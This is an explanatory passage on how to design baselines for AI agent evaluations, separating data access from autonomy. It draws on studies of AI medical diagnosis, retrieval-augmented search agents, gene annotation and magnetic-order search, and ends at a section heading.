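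The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say its most notable limitation is the small sample. They ran each case once, gave the agent single slices of scans instead of whole series, and covered only oncology. The 109 statements came from 20 patients, so one misread scan could make the agent fail on several statements.

### Doctors with and without reference books

Access covers more things when the baseline is a person. Studies of AI diagnosis have differed in whether doctors had the patient's test results, a textbook, a search engine or a colleague to ask.

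*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a disease. A language model with the full case file provides only the information the diagnostician requests. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a ranked list of hypotheses and one who argues against the leading one. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, one version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one generalist physicians from the US and the UK averaged 19.9%, and the paper bases its claim of fourfold accuracy on this comparison.

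The physicians could get the same patient data as the AI through the same question-and-answer system, with no limit on time or on the number of tests. But the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The researchers also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability.

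On a strict definition, the doctors and the AI had close to equal data access. Neither had a search tool, and the AI could only ask questions, order tests or diagnose. But doctors normally look up what they don't remember, while a model can draw on far more medical text from its training, which doesn't count as access. The result supports a claim about generalists working from memory, but it is weaker evidence about doctors at work. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that practising doctors can use textbooks, colleagues and even language models, and can refer hard cases to specialists. They call their physician figures a "first-order approximation".

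The physicians also controlled their own steps as fully as the AI did, so autonomy can't explain the 60-point gap. Most of the lead came from o3 itself, which scored 78.6% without the virtual panel, using a simple prompt and the same access to the cases. The panel raised that to 81.9% when it had no budget limit, a gain that wasn't statistically significant, and to 85.5% when several panels ran in parallel and another chose the final answer. Its clearer benefit with o3 was to cut the estimated cost per case, from $7,850 to $4,735 without the budget limit. The panel improved weaker models' accuracy more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

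One version of MAI-DxO diagnosed from the opening sentences of the case alone, which corresponds to Y(0,0). The full panel differs from that version in both autonomy and data. Earlier researchers had put the whole case in the prompt, but none of the five versions of MAI-DxO did that.

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a newer study in *Science*, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), in which some physicians had references. According to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO scored 83% on the 304 hard cases, while physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web search. The reported advantage depends on which baseline is used. 박 describes the system as up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, using the 22%, whereas Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors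 in complex diagnoses*, describes it as "more than twice as accurate", which fits the 36%.

The 2025 physicians scored 19.9% without references, and the 2026 physicians scored 36% with them. The 16-point difference measures the effect of references only if the two groups were equally able and diagnosed equally hard cases under the same conditions. Physicians vary a great deal, and the best one in the 2025 study scored 41% without references, more than the 2026 average with them. The choice of cases also matters. The 2025 physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, and the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full 304.

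The 22% and the 36% are a better comparison, but the same conditions apply. If the doctors and cases did match, references raised physicians' accuracy by 14 points and cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47, so the lack of references would explain less than a quarter of the original lead. The 14 points could also overstate how much reference books help, because a doctor who can search the web might find the published case itself unless the researchers prevent it.

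Even if doctors have access to references, a study must still choose which doctors to test. 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and generalists, while in practice specialists or teams handle such cases. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether a frontier AI system should be compared with one physician or a hospital-like team. A team knows more than a single generalist, so comparing the AI with a team would test a different claim.

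Restricting a test to text can handicap doctors too. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study whose researchers stressed that the AI used only text, while clinicians must also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. If both sides get only the text, their access is equal, but only the doctors lose information they would normally use.

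The newer Microsoft study included a second set of cases, from US emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. This 33-point gap is smaller than the one on the journal cases, but the cases differ, so the change can't be attributed to access. All of these tests were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish patient outcomes.

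### Web search that added two points

Unequal access doesn't always produce a large gap. *NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 252 questions that users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese photo-sharing platform, asked other people about their pictures, such as whether a piece of jewellery was genuine or whether food had spoiled. Experts distilled the reference answers from the replies.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was tested both as a baseline, with only the photo and the question, and as an agent that could also search the web, open pages and search for images. The baseline answered 90 questions correctly (35.7%) and the agent 95 (37.7%). The agent corrected 33 of the baseline's errors but got 28 questions wrong that the baseline had got right. If search made no difference and each of those 61 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of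 the time.

The same model gained 14 to 43 points from agentic search in ten other benchmark settings, so something about these questions kept the gain small. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.12% of 1,623 web searches and 5.69% of 334 page visits produced useful evidence. They suggest that the agent had trouble getting relevant material from Chinese social media and niche expert communities.

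The agent's own choices may also have lowered its score. Jiang and colleagues had a model sort the agent's 157 wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 111 of them to a loop in which the agent settled on a wrong idea early and then searched for support. If that is right, autonomy lowered the score on some questions while data raised it on others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. But the study measured only Y(0,0) and Y(1,1), so it can't confirm this.

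The counts of 33 and 28 may not reflect the effect of search alone, because a second run of the baseline, still without search, would probably have fixed some errors and introduced others. The researchers had also used the baseline model to gauge the difficulty of candidate questions before making their final selection, so its score may differ from what it would get on fresh questions. That model also graded the answers. The model that sorted the agent's 157 wrong answers attributed 15 of them to a subjective reference answer or strict grading.

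Changing the model made more difference than adding search. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 52.8% of the questions correctly without any retrieval, 15 percentage points more than the Qwen agent with access to the whole web.

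## Comparisons of memory, fixed retrieval and agent on one task

Most of the comparisons above lacked Y(0,1), the score with data but no autonomy. Other researchers measure it by running three systems on one task.

| System | Cell | How it gets information |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book** | Y(0,0) | The model answers from the question alone. |
| **Fixed retrieval** | Y(0,1) | A program runs a search that the designer set in advance, and the same model answers from the results. |
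| **Agent** | Y(1,1) | The same model chooses its searches and decides when to answer. |

The retrieval step is the change in score from closed-book to fixed retrieval, and the agent step is the change from fixed retrieval to the agent. In a well-matched comparison, the retrieval step is the data effect of the data-first split and the agent step is its autonomy effect.

All three systems need the same model, instructions, answer format and scorer. The fixed-retrieval system and the agent also need the same corpus and search engine, and if one can open whole documents, the other should receive them too. Agents usually make more model calls, so evaluators have to match computation separately.

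Some comparisons leave out fixed retrieval. *CMASS* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models on 423 questions, both closed-book and inside a search agent, and states that its comparisons don't isolate search policies from reasoning ability or prior knowledge.

In *iAgentBench*, Dammu, Roosta and colleagues (2026) ran all three systems with four models on 500 questions from each of three tests. Their fixed-retrieval system received the first page of results from a web search. Their agent reflected on the retrieved evidence in a loop of several steps. Each cell below gives the change from memory to fixed retrieval and then from fixed retrieval to the agent, in percentage points.

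| Model | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | iAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | +50.0, −2.4 | +12.6, +9.0 | +6.4, +3.4 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | +48.3, +16.9 | +8.1, +22.1 | +17.6, +9.6 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | +53.4, +9.0 | +15.4, +6.6 | +15.2, −7.4 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | +60.8, +6.4 | +12.8, +14.6 | +16.0, −2.2 |

Fixed retrieval adds the most on SimpleQA, partly because its designers picked short factual questions that GPT-4-type models got wrong, which made low closed-book scores likely. On HotpotQA, the multi-passage test from the ReAct study, Llama gained much more from the agent loop than from the first page of results. On iAgentBench, whose questions concern news events and need several sources, Mistral gained 15.2 points over its closed-book score with fixed retrieval but only 7.8 with the agent. With 500 questions, a loss of two or three points from fixed retrieval to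 the agent could be chance, but Mistral's 7.4-point loss is probably too large for that.

### Four harnesses for fruit-fly genes

FlyBase is a database in which experts record what papers report about fruit fly genes. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems could do this work for 100 genes. Each system received a gene's symbol and a short description, and had to list the gene's functions, the parts of the body where it is active (its expression), and the other names scientists have used for it. Functions and body parts had to come from ontologies, which are standard vocabularies with a code for each term. The evidence was in a corpus of 16,898 full-text papers. The score is recall, the share of the experts' entries that appear near the top of a system's list, with partial credit for closely related functions and body parts.

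GPT-5-mini ran in four harnesses:

- **Memorization** had no access to the papers.
- **The pipeline** searched, fetched the top papers, extracted statements from each, matched them to ontology terms and compiled the lists, always in that order.
- **The single agent** chose its own searches and ontology lookups, and kept the text of every paper in one context window.
- **The multi-agent harness** had a coordinating model that gave papers to helper models and saw only the annotations they extracted.

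The table gives recall in percent and the cost per gene. The three harnesses with papers could read up to 16 for each gene.

| Harness | Autonomy | Papers | Functions | Expression | Synonyms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memorization** | Yes | No | 49.6 | 39.7 | 37.4 | $0.06 |
| **Pipeline** | No | Yes | 48.9 | 41.9 | 40.5 | $0.10 |
| **Single agent** | Yes | Yes | 47.6 | 48.9 | 49.2 | $0.85 |
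| **Multi-agent** | Yes | Yes | 53.6 | 58.5 | 57.3 | $0.37 |

The multi-agent scores have 95% margins of error of 3.1, 4.4 and 6.6 points. Zhang and colleagues plot the pipeline's margins but don't give the numbers. If those margins are about as wide, the multi-agent harness clearly beat the pipeline on expression and synonyms, but its 4.7-point lead on functions is uncertain. The margins account for the choice of genes but not for variation between repeated runs.

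In Memorization, the model kept the single agent's loop and ontology tools, so it could look up a term, reject it and try another. This makes Memorization close to "autonomy only", or Y(1,0), although it resembles the closed-book condition. The match is inexact because ontology lookups supply data, namely codes that nobody could work out from the question. But all four harnesses could match terms to the ontologies, so the papers are the main data that vary. The cell with neither autonomy nor data access is missing. The researchers could have filled it by asking the model for its three lists in a single call and having a program match the terms to codes.

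An evaluator who mistook memorization for the closed-book condition would calculate retrieval steps of −0.7, 2.2 and 3.1 points and agent steps of 4.7, 16.6 and 16.8, and would conclude that the papers hardly mattered. But the pipeline and memorization differ in both autonomy and data, in opposite directions:

Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

The left side is the effect of data without autonomy minus the effect of autonomy without data. This difference can be small when both effects are small or when both are large. If a plain model without papers would have scored 37 on synonyms, the papers alone add 3.5 points and the loop alone adds 0.4. If it would have scored 20, the papers alone add 20.5 points and the loop alone adds 17.4.

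The study supports two cleaner comparisons, which involve different agents. Memorization uses the same design as the single agent but without the papers, so the difference between their scores is what the papers add to an agent loop. That difference is −2.0 points for functions, 9.2 for expression and 11.8 for synonyms. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 4, 18 and 20 points, but they compare memorization with the multi-agent harness, which also has a different design. About half of the expression gain (9.6 of 18.8 points) is the multi-agent harness's lead over the single agent, which had the same papers available.

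The multi-agent harness is the better match to the pipeline for measuring the effect of autonomy, because neither collects all the papers' text in a single context window. The harness led the pipeline by 4.7, 16.6 and 16.8 points.

These leads probably don't come from finding better papers. With 16 papers per gene, the three systems retrieved similar shares of the papers that the experts had cited for their entries (39.6% for the pipeline, 40.9% for the multi-agent harness and 36.3% for the single agent). The agents' searches helped more when they could read only one paper per gene, with 12 to 13% retrieved against the pipeline's 8.4%. Searching can also help on particular genes. For one gene, the single agent read that the mammalian counterpart is called LRPPRC, searched for that name, and found two papers containing four of the experts' annotations.

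A more likely explanation is how the systems used the papers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the pipeline couldn't recover from a wrong match to an ontology term, whereas the agents could try again. The pipeline also seems to have made little use of the model's memory. With one paper per gene, it found 13.8% of the synonyms, compared with the 37.4% that the model recalled without any papers, apparently because it listed only the synonyms it had extracted. Adding the memorization harness's answers to its lists would have cost about six cents per gene and might have made the pipeline a much stronger baseline, but the researchers didn't test this.

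The scoring rule also affects the agent step. On functions, the 4.7-point lead is based on the first 30 entries in each list. When only the first ten are scored, the multi-agent harness leads by 19.1 points, 52.7 to 33.6. The pipeline produced many wrong candidates, and its correct ones were more likely to be scored in a longer list.

Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, did worse with the papers. It scored 29.0, 26.4 and 16.0 in the memorization harness but only 3.5, 2.6 and 1.8 as a single agent with papers. In that setup, it returned failed or empty output for 94 of the 100 genes because of tool errors and text that overflowed its context window. The lower scores are a real loss for that system, but they are weak evidence of how useful the papers' contents were.

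### A magnetism agent with more to read

A material's magnetic order is the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments line up. Many patterns are possible, and physicists need to know the order to start certain calculations. A full description includes the type of order and a propagation vector, which describes how the pattern repeats through the crystal. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) built an agent that searches published papers for a material's magnetic order. They tested it on 18 materials, running each six times in each condition, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 on correctness, detail, citations and whether the most confident answer was a current one.

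All three conditions used Claude Sonnet 5. The model scored 0.548 closed-book and 0.676 when given the abstracts from one fixed search, and the agent scored 0.839. Fixed retrieval thus improved on the closed-book score by 0.128 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.255), and the agent improved on fixed retrieval by 0.163 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.229).

Sun and Peng took unusual care to keep the rest of the comparison equal, but they still made two mistakes during development. At one point, only the agent had to state the temperature at which an order applies. The scorer skipped its temperature check when an answer gave none, so leaving it out could only help the other two conditions. At another, only the agent had received the definition of a correct match and the guide to stating confidence, so the comparison partly measured the effect of having the scoring rules. Each mistake changed a result without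 causing a visible error. The researchers then wrote an automatic test to check that the shared parts of every prompt are identical, character for character.

But the comparison between the fixed search and the agent is still confounded. The fixed search sent one query, the material's name followed by "magnetic structure", to one database and put up to 80 abstracts into the prompt. The agent searched four databases, chose its own queries, and could read the full text of up to 20 papers. Sun and Peng acknowledge these three differences and say they can't tell how much each contributes to the gain. Only the repeated, self-chosen searching is a matter of autonomy, since the extra databases and the full text are data access. The agent also had a tool that compared two descriptions of a magnetic order using the same code as the scorer, while the other conditions had the comparison rule only as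 text.

The scores for detail suggest that the full text mattered a great deal. They put the conditions in a different order:

| | Closed-book | Single search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | 0.536 | 0.743 | 0.874 |
| **Detail** | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.730 |
| **Orders with no propagation vector** | 32% | 85% | 50% |

Given only abstracts, the model usually named the right type of order but left out the propagation vector. Detail makes up a quarter of the total score, so the rise in the detail score from 0.411 to 0.730 accounts for about 0.080 of the 0.163-point gain from using the agent, or about half. A program without an agent might achieve some of that gain by querying all four databases and adding the text of the top 20 papers to the prompt. With the agent's limit of 8,000 characters per paper, this would add at most 160,000 characters, which current models can process. If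 that system scored close to the agent's 0.839, the agent's choices would have added little.

The closed-book model's average of 0.721 overstates its performance because it excludes the three materials the model did worst on. The scorer can assess detail only when an answer matches a known order, and the closed-book model's answers did so for 15 of the 18 materials, while the agent's did so for all 18.

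The retrieval step is also sensitive to how the researchers scored the answers. Sun and Peng changed some scoring rules after reading the answers, always for all three conditions. Without those changes, the scores would have been 0.529, 0.567 and 0.712. The changes kept the conditions in the same order and raised the agent step only slightly, from 0.145 to 0.163, but they more than tripled the retrieval step, from 0.038 to 0.128.

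The agent didn't fully control its steps either. It ended 78 of its 108 runs by giving an answer, and the program stopped the other 30 because the searches or the reading had stopped producing anything new. On one material, Ba₂CeIrO₆, the program ended five of the six runs early, often before the agent had found the study that settles the order. None of the six answers cited that study. An earlier version of the agent without the early stop had found it through searches that didn't name the material, and cited it in five answers. This is some evidence that letting the agent keep searching helps on obscure materials, although the two versions ran in separate experiments.

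### Newer models that remember more

Sun and Peng repeated the experiment with three newer models, running each material three times per condition.

| Model | Closed-book | Single search | Agent | Retrieval step | Agent step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 | +0.128 | +0.163 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.679 | 0.701 | 0.853 | +0.022 | +0.152 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.828 | −0.041 | +0.096 |
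| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.831 | −0.095 | +0.121 |

The agent's scores hardly differ between models, while the closed-book scores rise by up to 0.257. With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the agent's lead over the closed-book model is small, and its interval includes zero. These two models gave correct propagation vectors from memory for materials on which Sonnet 5 gave wrong ones.

The same two models scored lower with the single search than in the closed-book condition. That difference is also within the uncertainty, but every model's answers were least detailed with the single search, so the abstracts may have led the models to answer more vaguely than they could have from memory. For Opus 5.5, the agent step is 0.121, but the agent's lead over the closed-book model is only 0.026. If the single search did lower the score, most of the agent step only makes up for that loss. An evaluator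 who skipped the closed-book condition would see only the 0.121 and might credit all of it to autonomy.

### An engineered pipeline against an agent

A single search is the simplest kind of fixed retrieval, and companies often build something better. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a pipeline that had extra components to address known weaknesses (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation). They left out the closed-book condition, so their results concern only the step from fixed retrieval to an agent. Both systems searched the same document collections, which covered finance, general questions, Wikipedia claims and an English grammar forum. The agent could only search or answer. The researchers gave it no other tools because these would have added capabilities that the pipeline lacked, confounding the comparison.

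They tested the components separately. The first component decides whether a question needs a search. The pipeline compared each question with stored examples of suitable and unsuitable ones, while the agent used its own judgement. Both were scored on F1, which combines the share of necessary searches a system made with the share of its searches that were necessary. The agent did slightly better on finance (98.8 to 95.7) and grammar (99.8 to 96.6). On Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 64.6 to the pipeline's 87.9, because it searched for 49.3% of the claims that needed a search. The grammar forum has an obvious subject, but a factual claim can be about anything, and the model may have judged that it could answer without searching.

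The second component rewrites the question to resemble the documents. The researchers measured how high the relevant documents ranked in the top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 50.3 with the original question, 52.8 with the pipeline's automatic rewriting and 55.6 with the agent's rewriting. Most of the agent's advantage came from the general questions, where it led the pipeline by 7.8 points. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute this advantage to the agent's freedom to decide whether and how to rewrite. However, the agent's prompt included the instruction that it "must always write a passage" when composing a query, which may explain part of the gain.

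For the third component, the pipeline used a small model to re-rank the first 20 results, while the agent could choose to search again after seeing its results. On the same scale, averaged over finance and grammar, the pipeline with both rewriting and re-ranking scored 49.5, plain search 45.5 and the agent 43.9. The agent searched again only 10% of the time, and when it did, 53% of the documents stayed the same. The agent had no re-ranking model, so its 5.6-point deficit against the pipeline doesn't show that autonomy did harm. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest adding a re-ranker to agents, which would also make the comparison fairer.

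The final answers are what a user sees. On the finance questions, a separate model judged whether each answer was correct and complete.

| Model | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 51.4% | 58.4% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 93.7% | 91.0% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 95.5% | 91.8% |

The agent was ahead only with the smallest model, and it cost more. Averaged over five models, it processed 2.7 times as many input tokens (the units of text providers charge for) as the pipeline on finance questions and 3.6 times as many on grammar questions, and took about 1.5 times as long. It never used more than three turns in these tests, so agents that search for longer would cost even more. For this finance task, a company that already had the pipeline would pay more for an agent and probably get slightly worse answers.

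### The fixed baseline sets the size of the gain

When the model, corpus, search engine and scorer are the same, the difference in score between the agent and a fixed retrieval pipeline measures what the agent's choices add to that pipeline. This difference depends on the pipeline as well as the agent, because a better pipeline leaves less for the agent to improve.

*BELIEFRAG* (Pu, 2026) compares several fixed baselines using the same model, search engine and limits. Answers to 600 questions from six tests were scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the right answer. The model scored 0.407 without searching, 0.514 with one fixed search, and 0.555 with a fixed schedule of several searches. Pu's system, which checks after every search whether the evidence is sufficient and chooses its next action accordingly, scored 0.572. It therefore leads the model without search by 0.165, the single search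 by 0.058, and the fixed schedule by 0.017. The smallest lead might be chance, since the fixed schedule won on two of the six tests, but Pu's system used 39% fewer tokens.

Pu's system is not strictly an agent, because the designer's rules choose its next action, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. Pu also tested a system that prompted the model to run its own searches, which scored only 0.240, well below the closed-book model. It used the format of search agents that other researchers had trained to search, but without that training. Autonomy can therefore look harmful if the agent is badly built, or valuable if the pipeline is.

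A comparison between an agent and a pipeline depends on the search engine each one uses. In the fruit-fly study, Zhang and colleagues replaced the single agent's word-matching search with one that matched both words and meanings. With eight papers per gene, this raised the agent's recall of synonyms from 48.6 to 58.1%. When both systems used word matching at that budget, the agent led the pipeline by 13.2 points. Giving only the agent the better search method would therefore have raised its apparent lead to 22.7 points without any change in its autonomy.

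*AgenticRAG* (2026), which describes an agent for company knowledge bases, reports a large improvement from a single search to full agentic tool use. The company's search engine gives up some retrieval quality for speed and scale, so a single search may have missed a lot that an agent could find by trying again. In contrast, *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) reports that a single query, which a model wrote using information about the index, found more of the relevant pages than agents that searched repeatedly and read the results as they went. However, the agents used a different search engine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the query's quality.

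Similar total scores can hide large differences between a fixed pipeline and an agent. In a competition on Ukrainian documents, *Toward Agentic RAG for Ukrainian* (2026) reports total scores of 0.7664 for its best fixed pipeline and 0.7668 for its best agentic one. The agentic system answered far more accurately (0.814 to 0.633) but was worse at identifying the right pages (0.625 to 0.814), possibly because its rephrased queries found different pages on the same subject. Whether the agent is an improvement therefore depends on whether the user needs answers or page references.

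An agent can help most when the first search misses the key document. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), this happened on 18 of 120 questions. The agent found the document in a later round of searching, and on those questions it scored an average of 0.54 points higher than fixed retrieval. Its freedom to change direction could also lead it to plausible but wrong evidence, and on one question it scored 2.00 while fixed retrieval scored 4.75. Scores for memory, fixed retrieval and the agent aren't enough to tell whether the agent found better evidence or used it better, so some researchers give the agent's evidence to a model that didn't gather it.

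## Baselines that are given all the relevant data

An agent may beat a baseline that uses a fixed search only because the search missed the decisive document. A full-information baseline avoids this problem. It is a model without autonomy that receives, in one prompt, everything relevant that the agent could have found. If the model and instructions are the same, the difference between the two scores is what the agent gained or lost by having to gather the data itself.

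In the second hospital's example, the chatbot scored 40 without records and 85 with the results that a nurse picked out, and the agent scored 72. The agent's lead over the plain chatbot then splits into what perfect evidence adds and what the agent loses by gathering its own:

72 − 40 = (85 − 40) + (72 − 85)

32 = 45 − 13

We can call the full-information score minus the agent's score the gathering gap, which is 13 points here. If the gap is large, the hospital should improve how the agent searches. If it is small and both scores are low, better searching won't help much, because the model fails even when given all the evidence. The gap can be negative if an agent that reads a few well-chosen items outscores a baseline that reads everything.

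### Ordering tests or reading the whole record

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap on real cases from 2,400 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. All the patients had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain, and each had one of four diseases: appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder; 648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis (inflamed small pouches in the bowel wall; 257).

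In the step-by-step version, the model read the history of the illness and could then request a physical examination, particular laboratory tests or a scan. A program returned what the hospital had recorded, and the model decided when it had enough information to make a diagnosis. In the full-information version, the same model got the history, the examination findings, the relevant laboratory results and the reports of all abdominal scans at once. In both versions, the researchers left out the radiologists' conclusions, which often named the disease. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four diseases.

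| Model | Step by step | Full information | Gathering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 Chat** | 45.5% | 58.8% | 13.3 points |
| **OASST** | 54.9% | 67.8% | 12.9 points |
| **WizardLM** | 53.9% | 65.1% | 11.2 points |

Part of the loss came from tests the models never ordered. WizardLM ordered a physical examination for only 63.9% of patients, although every guideline recommends one. OASST checked the pancreatic enzymes of 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis and diagnosed 44.1% of them correctly.

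But the gap also includes the trouble these models had operating the loop. When choosing an action, they made a formatting error once every two to four patients and requested a nonexistent tool once every two to five. They could take in only 4,096 tokens, about 2,400 words, so they had to summarise earlier results as the conversation grew, and the program forced a diagnosis if they still ran out of room. The instructions also differed, since only the step-by-step version required a treatment plan. That could matter, because small changes in wording had large effects on these models. In the full-information version, asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

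A model can diagnose well when given all the relevant data and still be unable to work through a case step by step. Clinical Camel, a model trained on medical text, had the highest full-information accuracy (73%) of the five models that Hager and colleagues tried. It couldn't carry out the step-by-step task at all, so they dropped it from that part of the study.

Four hospital doctors also diagnosed 80 of the patients, 20 with each disease. Three doctors in training in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a senior doctor in the United States scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors on the same patients. This comparison is fair in terms of access, because the doctors and the models read the same information in the same order. But the doctors never had to order a test, so some of the nearly 33-point difference between the trainees' 87.5% and OASST's step-by-step 54.9%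 exists only because the doctors were given the results.

### Whether newer agents still lose points

All three models in the table derive from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the gap may be a different size in current systems. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a larger gap with newer models. They turned about 1,000 published case reports into simulated oral examinations. The model questioned and examined a patient, gave a provisional diagnosis, and ordered tests before giving its final diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first choice was exactly right in 35% of cases when it gathered the information itself and in 69% when it got the full case. For o4-mini, the figures were 32% and 63%. Across six models, the gap ranged from 26 to 44 percentage points.

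The models often settled on a diagnosis too soon. When Chiu and colleagues had a language model sort the failures, it attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to stopping early and only 90 to inadequate tests. Some of the extra accuracy with full descriptions could be recall. The cases came from published reports, which Chiu and colleagues acknowledge the models may have seen in training, and a full description makes a familiar case easier to recognise than a few opening sentences do. Chiu and colleagues ran each model only once.

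The gap still existed in late 2026. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) builds a benchmark of 10,000 cases covering 19 diseases from discharge summaries in the same family of records that Hager and colleagues used. The larger models reached 82 to 88% as agents, far above the Llama 2 models, but the agentic version was still harder for most models than the full-information version.

Another study can't settle the question, because none of its models got the full record. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs on a hospital's own computers, so patient data need not leave the building. The agent talks to a simulated patient, requests examinations and test results, and submits a diagnosis within ten turns. With the open-weight model Qwen-3.5, it correctly diagnosed 90.04% of 551 patients on a test with seven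 diseases and 83.8% of Hager's original 2,400 patients.

On the first test, the main baseline was GPT-5.2, which scored 90.7%. It ran inside the same agent with the same tools and records, so the 0.7-point difference is between two models with equal autonomy and access. The second test had a weaker baseline, the highest earlier score for an open-weight model on the benchmark's public leaderboard (70.5%), which Zhang and colleagues quoted but did not rerun. The 13-point improvement could come from the model, the harness or the conversation with the patient.

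Qwen-3.5's agent score of 83.8% is well above the 58.8 to 67.8% that Hager's three models scored with full information, so the old figures badly understate what agents can now do. But a high agent score doesn't show how much accuracy the agent loses by having to gather the data itself. With the full record, Qwen-3.5 might score 84%, or it might score 95%, and a hospital would need to know which when deciding whether to improve the agent's test ordering.

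Zhang and colleagues adapted their design from MIRA, an agent that Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) described in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. In that study, four board-certified physicians had the same access to data as MIRA and also had to gather it themselves, by questioning the same simulated patients and ordering tests from the same records. On 311 cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time and the physicians 78.1%. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood tests in the records, while the physicians requested 28.3%. If the physicians had also diagnosed some patients from the full record, we would know whether requesting fewer blood tests lowered their accuracy. The 87.5 to 92.5% from Hager's doctors is not a good substitute for that comparison, because the doctors, patients and diseases were different.

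### Handing over the right documents

A patient's record is small enough to paste into a prompt, but for questions about the web, someone must first establish which pages are relevant. *BrowseComp-Plus* shows how much work that takes. It starts from BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, which are hard to answer even with a browser. The researchers gave the model o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. This failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 at least one page could not be downloaded. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that justified each clue, confirmed that the pages together were enough to answer the question, and searched for more pages if they weren't. Of the questions they checked, 830 passed.

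To add documents that could mislead a search, the researchers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones and collected the Google results for each. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 supporting documents and 76 distracting ones.

Because the corpus is fixed, the researchers could replace the search engine without changing anything else about the agent. They compared a keyword search engine with a semantic one, and also gave two of the models the supporting documents directly.

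| Model | Agent, word matching | Agent, meaning matching | Supporting documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not tested |
| **o3** | 49.3% | 63.5% | Not tested |
| **gpt-4.1** | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

For gpt-4.1, the gathering gap is 79 points with the first engine and 58 with the second. The model, the loop and the corpus are identical, so 21 points of the first gap came from the search engine and not from the model choosing poor searches. An evaluator who reports a gathering gap therefore needs to say which tools the agent had.

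The last column also shows where the two weaker models differ. As agents with the better engine, gpt-4.1 led Qwen3-32B by 25 points. When both models were given the documents, gpt-4.1 led by 10 points, and up to 6 of those came from questions whose documents didn't fit into Qwen3-32B's context window. Qwen3-32B could use the evidence nearly as well when it was supplied, but as an agent it averaged fewer than one search per question, despite an instruction to use the tool.

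Each search gave the agents only the first 512 tokens of five documents, while the baseline received full documents. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document known to contain it. When gpt-4.1 was given a tool for opening full documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Limited access to the text therefore accounted for about 8 points of its 58-point gap with the baseline.

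Later agents have narrowed the gap. The strongest of the six models that Liu and Zhu ran on these questions in 2026 got 74.1% right, still 19 points below what gpt-4.1, a 2025 model, scored when given the documents. Researchers continue to use the corpus to vary the tools while keeping the data fixed. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the agent searches the same files with terminal commands instead of a search index.

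### Two checks with equal data

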